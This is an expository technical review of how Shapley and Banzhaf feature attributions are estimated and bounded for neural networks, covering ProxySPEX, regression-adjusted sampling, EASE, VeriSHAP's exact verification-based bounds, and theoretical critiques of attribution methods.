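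Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse. For example, if three words have a large joint effect, the pairs among them usually do too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, removing one player from one of the largest Fourier terms that SPEX found gave another of those terms more than 80% of the time.

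ProxySPEX runs the network on uniformly random coalitions and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree usually splits on one feature and then on a second within a branch, so it finds an interacting pair more easily if one of the two features also has an effect alone. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier terms of the fitted trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues tested this.

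They used between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n runs per input, which gives the following ranges:

| Task | Players | Number of players | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | words | 256–512 | 4,100–37,000 |
| Questions on several articles (HotpotQA) | sentences | 64–128 | 770–7,200 |
| Questions on a paragraph (DROP) | words | 256–512 | 4,100–37,000 |
| Matching images and captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | 710–4,400 |

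ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO without interactions and matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. Because fitting the trees also takes time, the speedup was only about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, the model that matched images with captions.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets. The evidence for hierarchy is also narrow, since it comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, both small by current standards.

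### Faithfulness and Shapley values

A high R² guarantees accurate Banzhaf values. The mean squared error of an explanation over all coalitions equals the sum of the squared errors in its Fourier terms, and β_i is −2F({i}). The squared errors in the Banzhaf values therefore add up to at most

4 · (1 − R²) · (variance of v)

If v has a standard deviation of 0.1 and R² is 0.9, the error vector has a length of at most 0.063.

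A high R² does not guarantee accurate Shapley values. Suppose a network outputs 1/2 if its first input is on, plus another 1/2 if all 50 of its other inputs are on. An explanation that mentions only the first input has an R² within 10^−14 of 1, because random coalitions almost never contain all 50 of the others. But each of the 50 has a Shapley value of 1/100, and together they account for half of the network's output on the full input. Butler and colleagues point out that a sparse Fourier representation is easy to convert to Shapley values. The conversion is exact for the representation, but the result can be far from the network's Shapley values.

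The same mismatch helps explain why Shapley values do badly when explanations are scored by R². Butler and colleagues report that SHAP's R² can be below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average output. On uniformly random coalitions, the best additive prediction uses the Banzhaf values as its coefficients. Shapley values solve a regression with different weights, so they can have a low R² even when a method estimates them accurately.

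### Sampling only what the surrogate misses

SPEX and ProxySPEX report the values of a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the game. Any error in the surrogate becomes an error in the attributions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* uses sampling to correct this error. For any surrogate f, linearity gives

φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f)

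If f is an additive function or a sum of decision trees, an algorithm can calculate φ_i(f) exactly without running the network. It then estimates only the Shapley values of the residual game v − f, using sample reuse.

The estimate is unbiased for any f chosen in advance, however poor a surrogate it is, because the first term is exact and the estimate of the second is correct on average. This argument would fail if f were fitted to the same coalitions that the correction uses. For example, trees that reproduce their training data perfectly would have zero residuals on those coalitions, so the correction would be zero. The paper therefore uses cross-fitting. It splits the sample into ten parts, fits a surrogate to nine of them, uses the tenth for the correction, and averages the results over all ten choices of the held-out part.

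The variance of the correction depends on the size of the residual v − f, not on the size of v. For a Banzhaf value, each sampled coalition contributes 2 or −2 times the residual. Suppose v has a typical size of 0.5 and we sample 10,000 coalitions. Without a surrogate, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01. With a surrogate f that is typically off by 0.05, the standard error is about 0.001. Matching that without the surrogate would take about a million coalitions. The paper proves a bound of this kind for all the values together, in which the squared error is proportional to a weighted average of the surrogate's squared errors.

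A better surrogate reduces the number of samples needed by a constant factor, but halving the error for a given surrogate still takes four times as many samples.

In experiments on eight datasets with 40 runs per feature, the version with boosted trees had an average squared error 11 times lower than permutation sampling for Shapley values, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. The version with a linear surrogate did not improve on Leverage SHAP. The two are identical without cross-fitting, and the linear version's average error was 17% higher with cross-fitting.

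The paper's largest reported gain is a factor of 390, for an average over 12 values that weight coalition sizes differently. This figure needs some context:

- It comes from datasets with at least 30 features, where the explained model was a random forest. Tree surrogates are well suited to such models. On smaller datasets, where the explained model was a neural network, the factor was 243.
- The methods in this comparison did not include Kernel Banzhaf. For ordinary Banzhaf values, the tree version's error was only about 2.4 times lower than that of the linear version, which is based on Kernel Banzhaf.

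The trees also need enough data to fit well. With only a few runs per feature, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP. ProxySPEX does better than KernelSHAP up to about five runs per feature but worse with more, because it doesn't correct its surrogate's errors.

### Choosing the surrogate and the coalitions together

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many other estimators also use a surrogate, even if their designers never mention one. With m sampled coalitions, the main part of the squared error is

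(1/m) · Σ_i Var( r_i(S) · (v(S) − h(S)) / q(S) )

Here q(S) is the probability of drawing S, r_i(S) is the weight of v(S) in player i's value, and h is the surrogate. Unbiased KernelSHAP uses h = 0, and ordinary KernelSHAP uses the best linear fit as h. Sample reuse for Banzhaf values uses two constants for each player i, the averages of v over coalitions with and without i. The rest of the error is small once m is larger than n by factors of log n.

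The formula shows that two common choices in regression adjustment are inefficient. One is to fit the surrogate to be equally accurate on all sampled coalitions, even though errors matter more where r_i(S)/q(S) is large. The other is to fix q in advance rather than sampling more often where the surrogate is poor.

Liu and colleagues propose an estimator, EASE, that adjusts both the surrogate and the sampling distribution. It uses 20% of its runs as a pilot sample to fit a surrogate and choose how often to draw coalitions of each size. It then draws the remaining coalitions from this distribution, refits the surrogate with more weight on the errors that matter, and corrects it by cross-fitting.

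The first comparison of EASE with regression adjustment used artificial games with 40 players. Each game had all 820 interactions of one or two players and 1,600 random interactions of 3 to 40 players. Both estimators used additive surrogates. EASE had lower errors, but its advantage shrank as the one- and two-player interactions became more important. When a simple surrogate already explains most of the game, better sampling has little error left to reduce.

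EASE also had the lowest error for most sample sizes on six real tasks. Its advantage was clear on three tasks and small on the other three, which used random forests on tabular datasets. Only one task involved a neural network, a vision transformer whose players were 16 image patches. That game has 65,536 coalitions, few enough to enumerate, so it doesn't show how well EASE works for networks with hundreds of inputs.

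Another 2026 method, PolySHAP, extends KernelSHAP's regression from single players to small groups. According to Liu and colleagues, this is equivalent to using a richer surrogate. With 100 players, including all pairs means fitting about 5,000 coefficients, so PolySHAP needs at least several thousand model runs unless it leaves out most pairs.

### Few important players

Having few important players is a different property from having few interactions, and the two call for different methods. If only 20 of 1,000 players ever affect the output, those 20 can still have a million interactions. An additive game has no interactions, even if all 1,000 players are equally important.

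When only a few players are important, an estimator can save samples by no longer sampling the others. Ghorbani and Zou did this in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which attributed an image classifier's performance to its convolutional filters. Their algorithm removes filters in random orders and stops sampling a filter once its confidence interval shows that it is not among the most important ones. They reported that removing the top 30 filters destroyed the accuracy of the image classifier Inception-v3.

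Stopping early for the clear cases can save many samples because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between a neuron's value and the cutoff. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 neurons have values 0.02 below the cutoff and the other 100 are within 0.002 of it. Determining which side of the cutoff the close neurons are on takes 100 times as many samples per neuron. Sampling all neurons equally would take about 50 times as many samples in total as stopping early for the clear cases. If many neurons have values close to the cutoff, stopping early saves little.

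Dropping players also saves few runs when every run is already used to estimate all players' values. With sample reuse, estimating Banzhaf values takes the same number of runs for ten neurons as for 10,000, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Butler and colleagues later used ProxySPEX to look for interactions between attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, as well as important individual heads. The players were the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A coalition's value was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history with all the other heads in those layers switched off. They evaluated 5,000 random coalitions, which took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

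When the fitted surrogate was used to choose which heads to keep, the pruned models were more accurate on the remaining questions than those chosen by a LASSO without interactions or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. This held for early, middle and late layers. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, were stronger in later layers. If this is true more generally, additive surrogates will work less well for late layers, and estimators will need richer surrogates or more samples for those layers.

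### Networks that lack the structure

None of these reductions in sample count holds for every network. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without sparsity. ProxySPEX can fail even on sparse games. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did poorly on a sum of ten random Fourier terms of five features each. In such a game, no feature has an effect by itself on average, so there is no signal to guide the trees' first split.

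A user can easily detect this kind of failure by measuring the surrogate's R² on new random coalitions, which takes perhaps 1,000 extra runs for the particular network and input to be explained. For example, if a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on, a surrogate without the 20-way term cannot predict its outputs, so the R² is about zero. Regression adjustment still gives unbiased estimates in this case, but it does not reduce the number of samples needed.

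The test cannot detect a rare trigger, such as a secret pattern over 20 players. Nearly every sampled coalition gives 0, so a surrogate that is always 0 fits the training and test coalitions perfectly, and the correction is also zero. If the pattern requires all 20 players to be present, sampling only mid-sized coalitions would miss a Shapley value as large as 1/21. Estimators of Shapley values therefore need to fit and test their surrogates on small and large coalitions as well.

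A surrogate can't help with some networks. The outputs of the network that evaluates a secret polynomial behave like independent coin tosses, so fitting a surrogate to the first few hundred doesn't help predict the next one. Whether a surrogate reduces the number of samples needed therefore depends on the network that training has produced.

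## How good are the estimates on trained networks?

The proven error bounds hold for every game and are often pessimistic, so only experiments can show how accurate an estimator is on trained networks. These experiments need exact values for comparison, and the only general way to compute them for an ordinary network used to be evaluating every coalition. With 30 features and 100 background rows, that takes about 100 billion runs of the network for each input explained.

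Researchers mostly tested estimators such as Leverage SHAP and Adalina on decision trees, because exact values are easy to compute for trees. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* and Liu and colleagues included neural networks, but only in games with few players. Results for trees may not carry over to networks, especially for estimators that fit a tree surrogate to the game.

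*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriSHAP, an algorithm that can compute exact Shapley values for somewhat larger networks and guaranteed bounds for even larger ones. It uses the network's weights, and its main tool comes from neural network verification, which proves statements such as "no small change to this image alters its classification".

### Bounding groups of coalitions

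To bound φ_i, VeriSHAP divides the coalitions of the other features into branches. A branch fixes some features as present and others as absent, and leaves the rest free. VeriSHAP starts with a single branch in which all of these features are free. At each step, it picks a branch and one of its free features, then splits the branch into one with that feature present and one with it absent.

For each branch, the algorithm finds a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the marginal contribution of i to any coalition in the branch. If Λ is the total Shapley weight of those coalitions, then

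Σ Λ · L ≤ φ_i ≤ Σ Λ · U

where the sums run over all branches. For a branch that fixes s features, r of them as present, the weight is

Λ = 1 / ( (s + 1) · C(s, r) )

This is the probability that, in a random order of the features, the r present features come before i and the s − r absent ones come after it. The free features can be anywhere in the order, so the formula doesn't depend on how many there are.

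For the second input of the neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1 and threshold 5, three splits are enough:

| Branch | Λ | Marginal contribution of input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 absent | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 present | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 present, 3 absent | 1/12 | 0 |
| 1 present, 3 and 4 absent | 1/12 | 1 |

If input 1 is absent, the total weight cannot exceed 4, so the neuron never fires and the first branch needs no further splits. After this first split, the Shapley value must lie between 0 and 1/2. The second split lowers the upper bound to 1/6, and the third gives the exact value, 1/12.

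Boetius and colleagues leave other attribution rules to future work, but computing Banzhaf values only requires changing the branch weight to 1/2^s. In the example, the last branch then has weight 1/8, which is the input's Banzhaf value.

### Propagating bounds through the network

To find L and U, VeriSHAP lets each free feature be partly present. Feature j enters the network as m_j·x_j + (1 − m_j)·z_j, where m_j can be any number from 0 to 1. The algorithm then calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If there are several background rows, it averages the bounds over them.

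The simplest method passes an interval through each layer, but this can greatly overestimate the range. For example, in the model 2x_1 + 3x_2, with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, the first feature always contributes 2. If the second feature can vary between 0 and 1, the output lies between 2 and 5 with the first feature and between 0 and 3 without it, so subtracting the intervals only shows that the first feature's contribution lies between −1 and 5.

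Linear bound propagation instead bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the m_j. In the example, the term 3m_2 is the same with and without the first feature, so it cancels and leaves exactly 2. The same happens for every linear model, because a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, so the bounds are equal before the first split.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If a branch fixes enough features that no ReLU can change state, with or without i, the network is linear on that branch and i's contribution is constant. The algorithm can then close the branch without evaluating its coalitions individually. If the network is only nearly linear there, the bounds are narrow and the branch adds little uncertainty.

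For the neuron with a secret pattern over 20 players, 20 splits give the exact value, while an algorithm that only queries the neuron needs about 940,000 evaluations. Once any of the 20 players is fixed contrary to the pattern, the neuron cannot fire, so every split closes at least one of the two new branches.

VeriSHAP saves little work on other neurons. For the neuron with ten weights of 12, ten of 11, one of 1 and a threshold of 121, intervals can close a branch only after about ten features have been fixed the same way. This leaves about 350,000 branches, a third of the number of coalitions. In the worst case, VeriSHAP splits until every branch holds a single coalition, which takes 2^(n−1) branches. Since exact values are #P-hard to compute, no choice of splits or bounds is likely to avoid exponential time for all networks.

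Boetius and colleagues' experiments used a version that handles all features at once. It bounds v itself instead of the marginal contributions, so it can share branches between features, but it can close a branch only if v is constant there. By the published formulas, this version no longer solves linear models in one step. If every feature affects the output, v is constant only on single coalitions, so the algorithm has to go through them all.

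Averaging the two enclosing linear functions over a branch, instead of taking their extremes, is a small change that would restore the result and give tighter bounds for other networks as well. The average can be computed because, under the Shapley weights, a free feature within a branch is present with probability (r + 1)/(s + 2).

### Running times and the width of the bounds

Boetius and colleagues trained fully connected networks on standard tabular datasets and explained ten test inputs for each, using 100 background rows. They compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, the SHAP library's optimised routine for enumerating all coalitions. The table gives median times on one GPU with a 600-second limit. "Within 10%" means that every Shapley value is known to within 10% of the network output being explained.

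| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
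| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 13 s | – | – |

On these datasets, the limit for exact values rises from 20 features to 25. Part of this gain comes from using less memory. ExactSHAP's time grew by about 5 seconds per million coalitions between 16 and 20 features. If it had enough memory to continue at that rate, it would need about 25 seconds for 22 features and three minutes for 25, which is no slower than VeriSHAP. This extrapolation is rough because the networks differ in size.

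The bounds extend much further, to 60 features, but bounds within 10% are too wide to separate most features from zero if the average output is close to zero. In that case, the 60 Shapley values for Sonar add up to about the output being explained, so they average less than 2% of it. In a separate test on one Sonar input, VeriSHAP narrowed the bounds to 1.13% in 400 seconds.

Sampling can reach similar precision quickly. If v ranges from 0 to 1 and the output is close to 1, permutation sampling estimates all 60 values to within 0.01 with 95% confidence using about 9 million runs. ExactSHAP made about 100 million runs in 9 seconds on the German dataset. VeriSHAP's advantage is therefore certainty, which matters most when a network might contain a rare trigger that random coalitions would miss.

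In the most striking result, VeriSHAP took 34 seconds to find the exact values for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 players and more than 10^19 coalitions. The all-zeros baseline probably helped a lot. If black pixels have the value 0, as is usual, a black square looks the same whether it is present or absent, and most MNIST images have a wide black border. VeriSHAP made at most about 2 million splits (512 rounds of up to 4,096), roughly the number needed to enumerate all coalitions of 21 players, so the image may have had few squares that mattered.

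Boetius and colleagues trained networks on Mushroom with one hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 neurons, and found that VeriSHAP's running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. The number of splits jumped between one neuron and two, but didn't increase substantially after that. This is consistent with the results on width, because Mushroom's 22 features form only about 4 million coalitions however wide the network is. Running time could grow exponentially with width only if there were more features.

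The shape of the learned function matters more. With the same eight hidden neurons, computing exact values took 25 seconds for ReLU but 670 for tanh, which curves everywhere. Most of the tanh time went into removing the last 0.1% of error, since getting that close took only 61 seconds. On three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP found no tight bounds, although the network with 28 features had only two layers of eight neurons. The width of the initial bounds strongly predicts how many branches will be necessary, so users can usually anticipate such failures.

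### How the estimators compare

Boetius and colleagues used exact values for networks with up to 25 features to test several estimators on games that were previously too large for such tests. They took the average input as the baseline and ran each estimator 100 times. Leverage SHAP had lower mean squared errors than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests. Linear MSR, the regression-adjusted estimator with a linear surrogate, closely matched Leverage SHAP.

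Tree MSR, the version with boosted trees, performed less consistently. In its original benchmark, which used 10 to 640 runs per feature, it could beat Leverage SHAP by several orders of magnitude at large sample sizes. On Boetius and colleagues' networks, its rank among the estimators varied by dataset. This fits the theory, since boosted trees resemble random forests more reliably than they resemble networks.

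Exact values were unavailable for Steel, so Boetius and colleagues measured each estimate's distance from the nearer end of its guaranteed interval. They call this an optimistic error, but an estimate inside the interval could be exactly right and still get a positive error. To be a true lower bound on the error, the measure should be zero for any estimate inside the interval.

They also increased the sample sizes on Mushroom, Default and Auto until each estimator ran out of GPU memory. None reached VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single run was much faster than VeriSHAP but gave no indication of its error, so they ran each estimator 100 times. The 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346 seconds on Mushroom, 123 on Default and 351 on Auto. VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25, 133 and 316 seconds, respectively.

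This comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage. The memory limit applies to these implementations, while permutation sampling and Adalina store only running averages and can continue indefinitely. Permutation sampling also gives a standard error from a single run, because it averages independent orders. The results still support using VeriSHAP to get very precise values for a small network.

An older test suggests that the software people use can be much less accurate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP library's feature rankings with exact ones for decision trees on six datasets with 6 to 10 binary features. SHAP ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%). For about 30% of the inputs, it put more than eight pairs in the wrong order, out of at most 45.

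These errors may not come from sampling coalitions, because ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to enumerate. They could come from the background data, since the exact values are for uniformly random inputs, while SHAP used a finite random sample. Ties may also explain many of the wrong pairs, because features of simple Boolean functions often have equal values, and any noise in the estimates ranks one above the other.

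### Irrelevant features with nonzero values

Huang and Marques-Silva also object to the exact values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They argue that an importance score should be nonzero for relevant features and zero for all others.

Their example has three binary features. The function outputs x_2 if x_1 is 1, and x_3 if x_1 is 0. When all inputs are equally likely, its Shapley values break both rules:

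- At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values of x_1 and x_2 guarantee this, and no other minimal set does, so x_3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is 1/8.
- At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Either x_1 and x_2 or x_2 and x_3 guarantee it, so all three features are relevant. The Shapley value of x_1 is 0, because it contributes +1/4 when only x_2 is known, −1/4 when only x_3 is known, and nothing otherwise.

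Banzhaf values are also 1/8 and 0 in these cases. A network with two hidden threshold neurons can compute the function, so the objection applies to networks. Using a fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem either. With an all-zeros baseline and the input (1, 0, 1), the irrelevant x_3 gets 1/2, and the relevant x_2 gets 0 because its value equals the baseline.

Huang and Marques-Silva searched functions of three and four features and found some in which irrelevant features rank above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of features.

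The value of 1/8 is correct as an average effect. Someone who knows nothing about the input expects an output of 1/2, and learning that x_3 is 1 raises this to 3/4. Once they learn that x_1 is 1, x_3 no longer matters. Shapley values average over all these states of knowledge, while relevance depends only on whether a set of features determines the prediction. The objection is serious for users who take a value of zero to mean that a feature played no part. It is unclear how often this matters in trained networks, because the evidence comes from small Boolean functions with uniformly random inputs.

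### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), themselves among the critics, argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the fault lies entirely in the usual value functions, not in Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a way to compute Shapley values for explanations and claims that this method overcomes all the reported limitations.

For example, let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The irrelevant features are then exactly the dummy players. Adding a feature never lowers v, so contributions cannot cancel, and only irrelevant features get zero. The Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at (1, 0, 1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1).

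This repair makes the values harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding relevance is NP-complete for deterministic and decomposable circuits, although ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for them. With a value function that respects relevance, Shapley values would therefore take more than polynomial time on these circuits, unless P = NP.

Even additive approximation is hard for neural networks. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let F be a logical formula with k variables, and let a network output 1 if an extra input y is 0 or F is true. The input to be explained has y = 1 and makes F false, so the output is 0. To make the variables hard to fix, the network computes each one as the parity of 10k separate inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are on.

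If F has no solution, y alone guarantees the output, and its Shapley value is 1. If F has a solution, a coalition can guarantee the output only if it contains y and all 10k inputs for at least one variable. In a random order, all the inputs for a given variable arrive before y with probability 1/(10k + 1), so the Shapley value of y is less than 0.1. An estimate within 0.4 of y's Shapley value would therefore show whether F has a solution, which is NP-hard to decide.

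Sampling fails here because one run of the network no longer gives an unbiased estimate of v(S). To check whether S guarantees a prediction, an algorithm has to rule out every exception, however rare. Changing the value function can remove sampling's polynomial-time guarantee, which holds for baseline and interventional values.

### Inferring what happens near the input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions reveal how a model's output would change if a feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or an auditor whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

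The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it has the efficiency property, meaning that its values add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear, in the theorem's sense, if it gives each feature of an additive model the same attribution it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

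A one-feature example shows why these properties are not enough. Suppose two models both output 0.2 at a baseline credit score of 500 and 0.5 at the applicant's score of 700. The first model's output rises steadily past 700, while the second's peaks at 650 and falls from there. A higher score would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, but completeness requires an attribution of 0.3 in both cases.

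In an additive model with many features, linearity makes each feature behave like this one. Any behaviour near the input is then compatible with any attribution, if the model can vary freely between the input and the baseline. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this because they can represent any piecewise linear function. The same holds for baseline Banzhaf values, which equal Shapley values in additive models.

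Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". They show that no test based on the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing over all models in the class. A positive value therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a value of zero doesn't imply that the output doesn't depend on the feature. They criticise a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

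This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether attributions are informative for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this question with a result for random polynomial models and with experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, where these methods could also fail on average.

The theorem also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. A user can avoid this condition by choosing a baseline entirely inside that neighbourhood. If the baseline is the same applicant with a credit score of 710, the attribution of the score is exactly the difference between the two outputs. But then the score is the only player, so no averaging over coalitions is needed.

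A different problem arises when features are strongly correlated, because many equally good models may then rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at the same time. Averaging attributions over an ensemble of models makes them more stable, but loses the full ranking within a group of correlated features. Exact values remain well defined for a single fixed network, but retraining the network may change them by more than any sampling error.

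Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of Shapley values but say they aim to compute a widely used quantity exactly, not to defend its axioms. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. Two runs of the network are enough to find out whether ten more points would help the loan applicant, while permutation sampling may need hundreds of thousands to estimate values that don't answer that question.
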